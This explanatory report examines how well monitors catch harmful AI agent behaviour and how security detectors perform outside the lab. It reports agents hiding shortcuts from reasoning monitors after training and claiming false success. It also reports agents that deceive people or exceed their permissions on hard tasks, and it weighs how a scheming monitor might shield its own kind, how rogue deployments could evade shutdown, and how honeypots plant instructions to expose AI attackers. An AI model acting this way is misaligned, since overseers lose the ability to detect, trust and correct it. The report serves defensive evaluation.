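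Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Within each group, they compared only models from different developers, so that a shared origin would not explain the result. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even though the similarity measure adjusts for accuracy. A second monitor from a different company may therefore be less independent than a buyer would hope, and its independence may decline as models improve.

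In their other experiment, nine models worked without an answer key to mark other models' written answers to 8,707 questions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The pattern held for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Judges also favoured similar models from other developers, not just those from their own family.

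These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. A fairly obvious mechanism could explain them, though. A judge without an answer key can check an answer only against its own knowledge, so it will pass any mistake it would have made itself. For a company, this is mainly a problem with accidents. If an agent deletes the wrong folder because it misread an instruction, a similar monitor may well misread the instruction too.

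Running one monitor repeatedly is the extreme case of combining similar monitors. In Anthropic's test with 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed the same 20 in all ten runs. The ten runs together therefore caught only 50% of the attacks, while an average run must have caught between 23% and 47%.

### Training that hides the evidence

A mistake in training can remove the evidence that a monitor gets from reading an agent's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn a reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

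Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone tracking only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of shortcuts did rise by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

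This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The explanation is fairly well supported, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa use this episode to explain why.

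Reasoning can mislead a monitor even without such a penalty. In Advani's study, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, had the highest rate of false success on tau2-bench, at 79% of its failures. Its reasoning often contained arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. A monitor that trusted this reasoning would have repeated the mistake, but it might have noticed the error if it had also looked at the results of the agent's actions.

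### How testers make harmful cases

Deliberate sabotage by AI agents is too rare to supply thousands of labelled examples, so testers have to stage it, and how they stage it affects the monitors' scores. For the sycophancy cases, Yang and colleagues kept a response only if the model gave the correct answer without the misleading hint and the suggested wrong answer with it. For specification gaming, two reviewers had to agree that the model had exploited a loophole and not merely failed. These rules make the labels trustworthy, but they also remove the ambiguous cases, which a monitor would probably find hardest. The published detection rates may therefore overstate how well monitors detect these kinds of misbehaviour.

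Engels and colleagues instructed their models to evade the Guards. They acknowledge that training models to do so would be more realistic, but they could not train the proprietary ones. A model trained to evade might do considerably better than one that has just learned the rules. Advani's false successes arose without a prompt to deceive, which makes them the most natural failures in these experiments, but they are not evidence about agents that try to avoid a monitor.

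An average over staged cases can also overstate how well a monitor would detect an evader that chooses how to misbehave. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, DeepSeek-V3, giving only a verdict, caught 83% of harmful responses overall, including 99% of safety violations but only 67% of sycophantic responses. An evader that could reach its goal either way would choose sycophancy, and the relevant detection rate would be 67% or lower, since some kinds of sycophancy are presumably harder to catch than others. A poor result in a staged test is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. A monitor that misses half of its testers' attacks is unlikely to do better against an opponent that can look for gaps, but a monitor that catches them all may still miss attacks the testers didn't try.

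A company can measure a monitor's false alarm rate without a staged experiment by running the monitor on its own ordinary sessions for a week and having staff check a sample of the alarms. That rate would be far more useful to the company than one from 1,505 harmless responses that somebody else chose.

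## Tests of detectors on computers and networks

A company that has no transcripts can look for AI agents, and for harm, in the telemetry from its machines. Researchers have tested detectors on this kind of data for decades and often report nearly perfect scores. The scores tend to drop when the harmless programs in the test resemble the harmful ones, or when the test data is newer than the detector's training data.

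### Finding agents that nobody approved

Canale and Soulis mapped the traces that AI agents leave on Windows computers and built a detector for agents that employees run without approval. The detector checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service and whether it runs commands, and combines this with evidence from installed software, settings and the history of programs run on the computer.

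The test used one laptop, 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs. Most of the agents sent harmless commands to a command shell and contacted a real AI service every few seconds with an invalid key, so no model answered. Three of the harmless programs ran the same scripts as three of the agents but connected to ordinary services, such as an index of Python packages. Five others repeated common developer tasks, and the last ran ordinary commands with a leftover AI setting.

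For comparison, Canale and Soulis tried a list of known program names and two rules based on behaviour. The narrow rule flags any script interpreter, such as Python, that has an encrypted web connection open and has started a command shell. The broad rule flags any program that meets both conditions. They ran the whole test five times and counted the result that occurred in most runs.

| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
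|---|---|---|
| List of program names | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
| Canale and Soulis' detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. Outside the staged test, the broad rule flagged a real coding agent on the laptop, along with a code editor and the program that runs the Windows desktop.

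The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the nine harmless programs were a random sample, a detector with a 30% false alarm rate would have about a 4% chance of flagging none of them. Canale and Soulis also changed the detector after seeing its mistakes, then tested the final version on the same programs. One early version had flagged a harmless program, and the next had missed four agents. They disclose this and say that the test is too small to rank detectors.

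Scanning within seconds of each agent's start also helped the detector. When Canale and Soulis scanned an intermittently active agent at 40 random moments, the detector found it 15 times, or 38%. If such an agent worked through eight hourly scans, and the scans were independent, the detector would have about a 98% chance of finding it at least once. If the agent worked for only ten minutes, the chance would be about 6%, because a scan would fall within only one in six such periods. For some AI services, the evidence expired within five minutes, so hourly scans would usually miss agents that used them.

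Canale and Soulis did not design the detector to catch people who hide agents on purpose. It missed all three agents in a separate test of its known limits.

### Authorised is not the same as harmless

Canale and Soulis argue that companies should not expect to find unapproved agents by their behaviour. An agent does what its user asked, with the user's permissions, so it may do nothing malicious. The company wants to know whether it authorised the agent, which depends on what the software is, which service it uses and what company policy allows. Two copies of a coding agent may behave identically even if one employee has permission to use it and the other doesn't.

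This is a good argument about authorisation, but it doesn't address harm. An approved agent still has the right identity if it deletes the customer database or an outsider hijacks it. Most unapproved agents probably do nothing worse than break a policy. A company can use identity checks to find out which agents it has and which machines deserve a closer look, but it still needs a way to judge what the agents do.

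Identity checks also depend on a list that somebody has to maintain. The detector's catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for AI services. While writing the paper, Canale and Soulis found that an earlier version lacked a range of network addresses that Anthropic had published. They also found that a folder they had treated as evidence of one GitHub tool was now also used by another. They compare maintaining the catalogue to maintaining antivirus signatures.

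The detector writes a summary after every scan, even when it finds nothing, so a machine that sends no summary for a day needs attention. This keeps the company from mistaking a broken or disabled detector for one that has found nothing, and it would be useful in almost any monitor.

### Why laboratory scores fail on real networks

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies rarely used machine learning to find intrusions on real networks, despite years of research and its success in fields such as product recommendation. Their main answer was that learning algorithms are much better at recognising things similar to their examples than at finding something new. Anomaly-based detection works only if its examples of normal traffic cover all harmless activity.

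Sommer and Paxson argued that plenty of unusual network activity is harmless, because the mix of applications and the length of connections can change greatly within hours. Mistakes also do more harm than in other fields. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but each false alarm takes an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be a disaster. If an alarm shows only that something is unusual, the analyst still has to work out what it means. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to look for narrow, well-defined threats and to study how a detector reaches its results.

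Language models can help with the last problem because they can explain an alarm in words. The tests by Abbasi and colleagues showed that newer monitors still have difficulty with unusual but harmless work.

Flawed experiments inflated the laboratory scores. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from the previous ten years of leading security conferences for ten common flaws. Every paper had at least three, and several of the flaws appeared in most of the papers.

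Spurious correlations, found in 20% of the papers reviewed, occur when a detector learns a feature that happens to accompany attacks in the test data. For example, if most of the recorded attacks come from one part of a network, the detector may learn to recognise those addresses instead of the attacks themselves. It would then score well on that data but miss attacks from elsewhere.

Another flaw is "data snooping", in which a detector benefits from information it would not have in practice. For example, researchers may choose the detector's settings after looking at the test results, remove odd cases using statistics from the whole data set, or train the detector on data recorded later than the cases it is tested on. A related flaw is choosing the alarm threshold on the test data. Real activity varies so much that the same threshold may give quite different error rates in use.

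Arp and colleagues also criticise papers that compare a complicated detector only with other complicated ones. They recommend trying simple methods first, as Advani did with word counts.

These counts show how common the flaws are, but not how much each one changes a score. To find that out, researchers have to repeat an experiment without the flaw.

### Malware from the future

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of training malware detectors on apps newer than some of those used to test them. They collected 129,728 Android apps dated from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. Many earlier studies had shuffled apps from all dates before dividing them into training and test data. Pendlebury and colleagues compared this method with training on apps from 2014 and testing on those from the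 next two years.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate and is low if either is low. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| All dates mixed together | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on earlier apps, tested on later ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

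Only the last row resembles real use. MaMaDroid's score of 0.32 on this data is poor, since a program that called every app malware would score 0.18.

This happens because malware comes in families of closely related programs. When researchers mix programs from different dates in both the training and test data, almost every family in the test data has a relative in the training data, and the detector only has to match similar programs. In real use, new families appear that were not in the training data. Harmless apps change as well, for instance when a new version of Android adds functions they can use.

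An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can hide how much detectors worsen over time. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test data, the two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 on later apps, but a program that called every app malware would have scored 0.95.

Even the realistic scores may be a little too high, because the tests left out uncertain cases. Pendlebury and colleagues labeled apps using VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. They counted an app as malware if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three programs, about 13% of the source collection. Arp and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *TESSERACT*, later advised researchers not to remove uncertain cases from test data.

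### Whether newer detectors age more slowly

Some recent detectors degrade much less with age, but they still degrade. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports a test on Windows malware in which a conventional detector trained on the first three months of a 14-month collection and then classified samples from each later month. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9986. But the researchers had set its threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and the actual rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. On the imagined fleet, going from 0.1% to 0.62% would raise false alarms from 1,000 to 6,200 a day, while the AUROC would barely change.

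Here too, the detector caught a smaller share of malware from new families (70% to 96%) than from known families (97% to 99%). New families grew from 1.3% to 18% of each month's malware. Retraining every month raised the detection rate in the last two months from 96.2% to 99.5%, and kept the false alarm rate below 0.2% in every month but one. The researchers recommend watching how many alarms a threshold produces, since this changes long before the AUROC does.

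Other researchers use language models to judge programs by what they do, hoping that this changes less over time than how the code looks. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a detector that compares a program's code with known code that does similar things. Its F1 score fell from 0.968 on samples from mid-2023 to 0.951 on samples from the second half of 2024. Over the same period, the score of an older detector, EMBER, fell from 0.948 to 0.905, and that of another, ResNeXt+, fell from 0.932 to 0.898.

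AsmRAG lost the fewest points, but it also started closest to a perfect score. Its distance from a perfect score grew by about half, from 0.032 to 0.049, and so did ResNeXt+'s. AsmRAG is more accurate than both of its rivals, but by this measure it deteriorates about as fast as ResNeXt+.

*Moirae* (2026) presents a group of AI agents that examine Android apps as they run, without first learning from labelled malware. The agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 61.5%. But the agents caught only about 77% of the malware from 2021, partly because some malicious behaviour did not occur while they were watching.

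This comparison may favour the agents. The conventional detector was trained on nothing newer than 2016, but a language model used in 2026 was probably trained on text written after 2021, which may include descriptions of the malware in the test. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the agents on malware that appeared after the model's training ended. The size of the agents' advantage is uncertain too. *MARD* (2026), which also finds that a team of AI agents stays accurate over time, reports 71% accuracy for the same conventional detector on apps from 2021, ten points higher than *Moirae* does.

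Detectors trained on recent data can also get worse quickly. Some malware keeps generating new internet addresses for contacting its operators, and *DRIFT* (2026) reports how well three detectors recognised such addresses over the years. Detectors trained on data from 2023 made few errors at first but became much worse within one or two years.

The usual remedy, according to *Trident* (2026), is to have experts regularly label some new samples and retrain the detector on them. Its success depends on the accuracy of the labels. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier research that found antivirus verdicts took about a year to stabilize, so a company that retrains every month must use labels that may still change. An extended version of their study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that detectors may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining.

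Monitors of AI agents may well become outdated faster than malware detectors, because each new model can change how every agent in a company works. Advani's classifiers already had this problem. The harmless activity that other security tools monitor is also changing quickly. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise.

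### Product tests that count false alarms

Tests by independent organisations avoid some of these problems because the test cases are recent and the seller doesn't choose them. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing organisation, tested 16 security products against 200 current web-based attacks in spring 2026. Its *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) reports false alarms as well as protection results. The table shows five of the products.

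| Product | Attacks stopped (of 200) | False alarms in the same test | False alarms on uncommon software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 200 | 2 | 0–5 |
| Elastic | 200 | 6 | 31–65 |
| Microsoft | 198 | 0 | 0–5 |
| ManageEngine | 196 | 16 | 31–65 |
| SenseOn | 191 | 1 | 6–15 |

Bitdefender and Elastic did equally well against the attacks, but Elastic raised many more false alarms on uncommon software. ManageEngine had the most false alarms in the main test but stopped no more attacks than its rivals. Small differences in the second column, such as two attacks out of 200, could easily be due to chance. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) covers the full four months of testing, which included 400 attacks. Three products tied for first place with a protection rate of 99.8%, missing about one attack each.

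None of the 16 products raised a false alarm on common business software. But AV-Comparatives advises organisations that often use uncommon software, or write their own, to consider the results in the last column. The advice applies to a company with coding agents, because its agents write new programs all day.

The false alarm figures are counts, so they can't be compared directly with the false alarm rate that the imagined fleet needs. They also depend on the products' settings, which AV-Comparatives let the vendors choose. Several vendors chose aggressive settings that a customer might not use.

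### What scripted attacks leave out

The products in that test mainly had to stop malicious files and websites. An intruder who is already inside a network is harder to recognise. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, tests products against such intruders in its ATT&CK Evaluations, which re-enact the methods of known hacking groups step by step and record what each product detects. MITRE (2025) does not rank the products, but vendors often advertise their own results as perfect.

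In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*, William Booth, who manages the tests, says that some products in the 2024 round detected 100% of the attack steps but had a false alarm rate of 90%. An alarm from such a product is almost worthless, because it multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.1.

The test can't show that a product's false alarm rate is low, though it can expose a product that flags nearly everything. According to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*, the round included 20 harmless actions in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase, where products also block attacks. A product with a 10% false alarm rate would have about a 12% chance of raising no false alarms on the 20 detection actions, but the fleet needs a rate about 11,000 times lower than that 10%.

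The next round, in 2025, included a test in which all the activity was harmless. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from three of the 11 vendors blocked some of it. One of the three was Sophos, which advertises 100% detection of the 90 smaller steps in that round's attacks. According to a footnote, this result comes from the "Configuration Change" run. In the 2024 round, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, vendors had a day to adjust their products after the first detection tests and try again. In a real intrusion, a company doesn't get a day to add the missing rules and face the same attack again. CrowdStrike (2025) also reported 100% detection, with no false alarms.

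A good result against one version of an attack may not carry over to another. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) compared evaluation rounds from 2020 and 2022. On average, products picked up about 80% of the techniques in both rounds, but results for the same technique often differed greatly between them, probably because attackers can carry out one technique in completely different ways that leave different traces.

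The scripts also come from public reports about known groups, so vendors have had time to prepare for their methods. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* therefore treats detecting such an attack as the minimum a product should do. The two groups in the 2025 round were human criminals and spies, and re-enacting their past methods can't show how a product would handle an AI agent that looks for a new route whenever something blocks it.

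Fewer vendors now take part in MITRE's tests, which makes the results less representative. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, counts 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, and a MITRE executive conceded that MITRE may have made it too hard. SE Labs, a British testing company, has started a rival programme that follows each attack from start to finish and will distinguish products that stop an attack early from those that detect it but let it continue. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027.

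The most relevant test for AI agents may be one that MITRE abandoned. In the 2025 round, an attacker was to change which login systems a company's network trusted, something administrators also do in their ordinary work. Forrester reports that MITRE dropped the test because the malicious changes were too hard to distinguish from legitimate ones.

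## Records from monitors in daily use

Researchers who test a monitor know which of their cases are harmful, so they can count the ones it misses. A company that runs a monitor every day learns that a case was harmful only if the monitor, an employee, an outsider or the attacker reveals it. The company's records are good evidence of how much work the monitor creates and how long problems stay hidden, but poor evidence of how much the monitor misses.

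### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, a team of analysts who sort through alarms and investigate the suspicious ones. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people from such teams and interviewed 21 from seven teams, five of them in the UK. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for a single team. Other estimates varied widely. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alarms investigated, while another found 50 in 200.

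The interviews suggest that the software was working correctly when it raised most of these alarms. Analysts distinguished false alarms, in which nothing relevant to security had happened, from "benign triggers", in which the monitor correctly detected its target but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java will raise alarms constantly at a company that has decided to keep its old versions.

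The distinction between the two is not always clear. One interviewee's customer sold a kind of folding table called a "drop table," which is also a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The rule matched the words it was written to match, but it is hard to call that a correct detection.

Analysts often need facts about the business to dismiss a benign trigger. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Another investigated a flood of unusual network messages that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. A monitor of AI agents would face the same problem. An agent's export of the customer database may be harmless because a manager asked for it in a meeting, but neither the telemetry nor the transcript would show the request.

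Alahmadi and colleagues found their interviewees through existing contacts with managers, mostly at European security firms, so the balance may differ elsewhere. But a much larger data set points to the same conclusion. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alarms from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre. Only 0.01% were related to successful attacks. They also sorted the other alarms from roughly the last two years of that period by cause. At least 49% were benign triggers, 27% were failed attacks, and 24% remained unexplained.

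The monitor's precision therefore depends on what counts as a correct alarm. At least three quarters of its alarms correctly identified the kind of event its rules described, but only about one in 10,000 corresponded to a successful attack.

### Twenty seconds per alarm

The research centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day and had nine people to deal with them. Software handled many of the alarms automatically, for instance by blocking the address that caused them, but about 13,000 a day might still need a person. If all nine people spent an eight-hour day on nothing else, they would have 20 seconds for each alarm.

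A proper investigation takes far longer. *SherAgent* (2026) reports a user study in which analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity alarm. At ten minutes each, 13,000 alarms would occupy about 270 people. Most of those alarms were presumably less serious and quicker to check, but a team of nine still has to dismiss most of them in groups or leave them unread. For the imagined fleet, the ten minutes assumed per alarm now looks optimistic. At 20 minutes each, checking 100 alarms a day would take 33 hours of work.

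Teams can reduce the number of alarms people have to read by sorting alarms better or by adding exceptions to the rules that produce them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that sorting leaves a rule intact, while an exception narrows it permanently, and finds that exceptions accumulate over time. Both methods look like progress in a monthly report, but only exceptions can make the monitor miss attacks it used to catch.

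Analysts who work for outside customers have the opposite incentive. Some told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on almost anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent or even being fined. The customer then has more alarms to sort.

Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target. Some months earlier, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector. It recognised the intruders' malware and raised an alarm, which a laboratory test would have counted as a success. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to another in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

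### How long intruders stay hidden

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) summarises the intrusions that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated during 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The table shows how the victims first learned of the intrusions. In ransomware cases, criminals usually lock a company's data and demand payment.

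| Source of the first warning | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Just over half of the victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves, up from 43% in 2024. The rest heard about it from somebody else.

Dwell time rose even though organisations got better at finding intrusions. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to more espionage cases and more cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Both groups had a median dwell time of 122 days. The IT workers are probably the closest human counterpart to an AI agent that misuses access its employer gave it, since neither has to break in. So 122 days may be a better guide than 14 to how long quiet misuse of legitimate access goes undetected. However, a company can read an agent's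 transcript, and it has nothing comparable for an employee.

A longer median dwell time can even be a sign of better monitoring, because the statistic leaves out intrusions that nobody has found. Suppose a company suffers five intrusions, finds two after five days each and never finds the other three. Its median dwell time is five days. If better monitoring had found the other three after 200 days each, the median would have been 200 days.

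A delay of minutes is too long for some attacks. Often one criminal group breaks in and another does the serious damage. Mandiant reports that the median time between the break-in and the second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An analyst who needs ten minutes to investigate the first alarm will usually finish after the second group has access.

### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

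AI developers have much richer records of their own agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the whole transcript, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the end of a session. It gives any suspicious case a category and a severity level, and people then review the case.

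Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI's staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as an agent that schemes coherently against its operators.

The workload is small. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, and each conversation counts as one transcript, about 50 transcripts in a million set off a moderate alarm, or roughly seven a day. Even if all of these alarms were false, the rate would be below 91 in a million, the highest false-alarm rate that a team checking 100 alarms a day could handle for the imagined fleet. None of the language-model monitors in the published experiments came close to a rate that low.

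However, a low false alarm rate is impressive only if the detection rate is also good, and OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in ordinary use.

The absence of alarms at the highest level has the same weakness. Either no agent schemed, or some may have schemed and the monitor missed them or rated them as less serious. If there were *N* incidents of scheming and the monitor caught each one independently with probability *d*, the chance of no alarm would be (1 − *d*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The table shows the largest *N* for which that chance is at least 5%.

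| Detection rate | Largest number of incidents |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Five months without a serious alarm are therefore strong evidence of good behaviour if the monitor is good, but very weak evidence if it is bad. The number of alarms does not show how good the monitor is, because it could miss any number of incidents if they were all of a kind it did not recognise.

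OpenAI has some evidence that the monitor works. According to Tarre, it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found other incidents that people would probably have missed. It also scored perfectly in a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, although OpenAI says this test was in several respects easier for the monitor than real use.

Less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic went unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. With 20 million transcripts, that could be up to 20,000 transcripts. These sessions are not a random sample, so good behaviour in the monitored traffic doesn't guarantee good behaviour in them.

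A clean record is also weak evidence about later models. In July 2026, four months after publishing its account, OpenAI linked its own agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### A model judging its own kind

One objection to OpenAI's choice of monitor is that a model may judge similar models poorly, partly because it may share their blind spots, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest.

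The other reason is more speculative. If a model began to scheme against its developer, a copy of it working as the monitor might deliberately not report the agent. The monitor would then fail in exactly the cases the highest severity level is meant for, and the developer would see no alarms, just as if nothing had happened.

There are good reasons to use a strong model anyway. In the experiments by Engels and colleagues, more capable models generally made better Guards, and an older model might not follow what a newer agent is doing. OpenAI says the misbehaviour it has found so far comes from agents trying too hard to complete a task, with no sign of goals beyond it. There is no obvious reason why a monitor with the same fault would protect other agents, though it might let too many of their shortcuts pass.

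A developer can reduce the risk by having several models read each transcript, including older models and some from other companies. It could also test whether the risk is real by giving the monitor harmful transcripts from its own model family and closely matched ones from another family. A higher miss rate on its own family would be evidence of a problem. The test would reveal shared blind spots, but it might not reveal deliberate protection, because a scheming monitor that recognised the test could behave well.

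### What agents inside AI companies could have done

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines what agents could have done without being caught. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored these models.

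METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

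METR's conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's five months without a serious alarm, because METR was judging what could have happened and the monitor recorded only what it detected. But the more reassuring half of the conclusion depends on the company actively investigating. Somebody has to suspect a rogue deployment before that happens, and the first sign of one may well have to come from a monitor.

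METR found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. An outside tester found gaps in one company's monitoring. METR still thought monitoring agents' reasoning was likely to work at the time, because the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. These models were also noticeably worse at stealth than at engineering.

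The companies had some influence over what the public learned. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information, and they could redact that information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions. The assessment covers models from the beginning of 2026, which is a more important limitation in December. METR expected agents to become capable of substantially more robust rogue deployments within months.

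### AI attackers on decoy servers

All of these monitors watch an organisation's own systems. Researchers can find out how many attackers on the open internet are AI agents by setting up honeypots, decoy computers that look vulnerable and record whoever tries to break in. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so nearly everyone who tries to log in has bad intentions.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, built decoys that are also designed to identify AI agents. The decoys show each visitor text containing an instruction unrelated to the attack. An ordinary attack program ignores the text, while an AI agent may follow the instruction. A person might follow it too, so the decoys also measure response times. In the researchers' trials, AI agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, too fast for someone who has to read and type.

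In its first three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, shows 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents by December 2025, or about one agent per 1.2 million interactions. Only three of the 14 also passed the speed test, or about one per 5.5 million interactions. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

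Such small counts could be too high or too low. If the test wrongly attributed one interaction in a million to an AI agent, it would have produced about 17 false detections, more than the total it found. Reworr and Volkov describe one early detection in which the visitor often took more than ten seconds to respond, and they think the visitor was probably a person.

The test can also miss agents, because an agent that ignores the instruction looks like an ordinary program. In the researchers' trials, agents built on GPT-4o always obeyed the most effective wording, but attackers may use other models, and newer models are probably harder to distract. If the decoys detected only one AI agent in ten, and all 14 detections were genuine, the true figure would be 140, or about eight in a million.

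Even that would make AI agents a tiny share of the visitors to these decoys through 2025, though their share of the danger could be larger. Simple programs try to log in to every computer they can find, so they make up most of any count of attempts, while a careful attacker with a particular target has no reason to visit a decoy. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their servers record only a small part of internet traffic and may miss attackers who aim at better-protected systems.

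One such campaign took place while the decoys were running. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that policymakers still lack the evidence to judge the size of the threat from AI attackers, and recommend that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on agents.

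Mandiant, which sees successful intrusions rather than attempts, also found little sign that AI was their main cause in 2025. It writes that the vast majority still resulted from basic human and organisational failures, although attackers were using AI to work faster.

None of this gives the base rate that the imagined fleet's operator needs, which is the share of its own agents' sessions that are harmful. The decoys measure what share of strangers' attacks come from AI. Something this rare is also hard to measure, since three confirmed cases in 16.6 million are too few to show whether AI attacks are becoming more common.

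### Estimating what nobody found

Yang and colleagues provide a rare count of the attacks a monitor missed in daily use. The research centre knew of 11 successful attacks during the four years of alarms. Its network monitor detected seven, and users, other parties or other tools found the other four. In three of those four, the attacker had done little on the network that the monitor could detect.

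The monitor detected 7 of 11 attacks (64%), but with so few attacks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 89%. The 64% also counts only attacks that somebody eventually found. If quiet attacks are harder for both people and the monitor to notice, the monitor's detection rate for all attacks is lower.

A second source of reports can be used to estimate how many harmful sessions nobody found. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. Suppose a monitor finds 60 harmful sessions in a year, employees independently report 20, and 15 sessions are on both lists. The monitor caught 15 of the employees' 20 cases, or 75%. If those cases are typical, the monitor's 60 catches are also 75% of the total, so there were about 80 harmful sessions. The two lists contain 65 different sessions, so about 15 were on neither.

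OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees reported, so the same method implies that it missed nothing. But if there were only 20 reports, for example, a perfect score would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. A bigger problem is that the reported cases are not typical, because employees report what they notice, and an agent that hides its actions well enough to escape the monitor will often go unnoticed by its user too.

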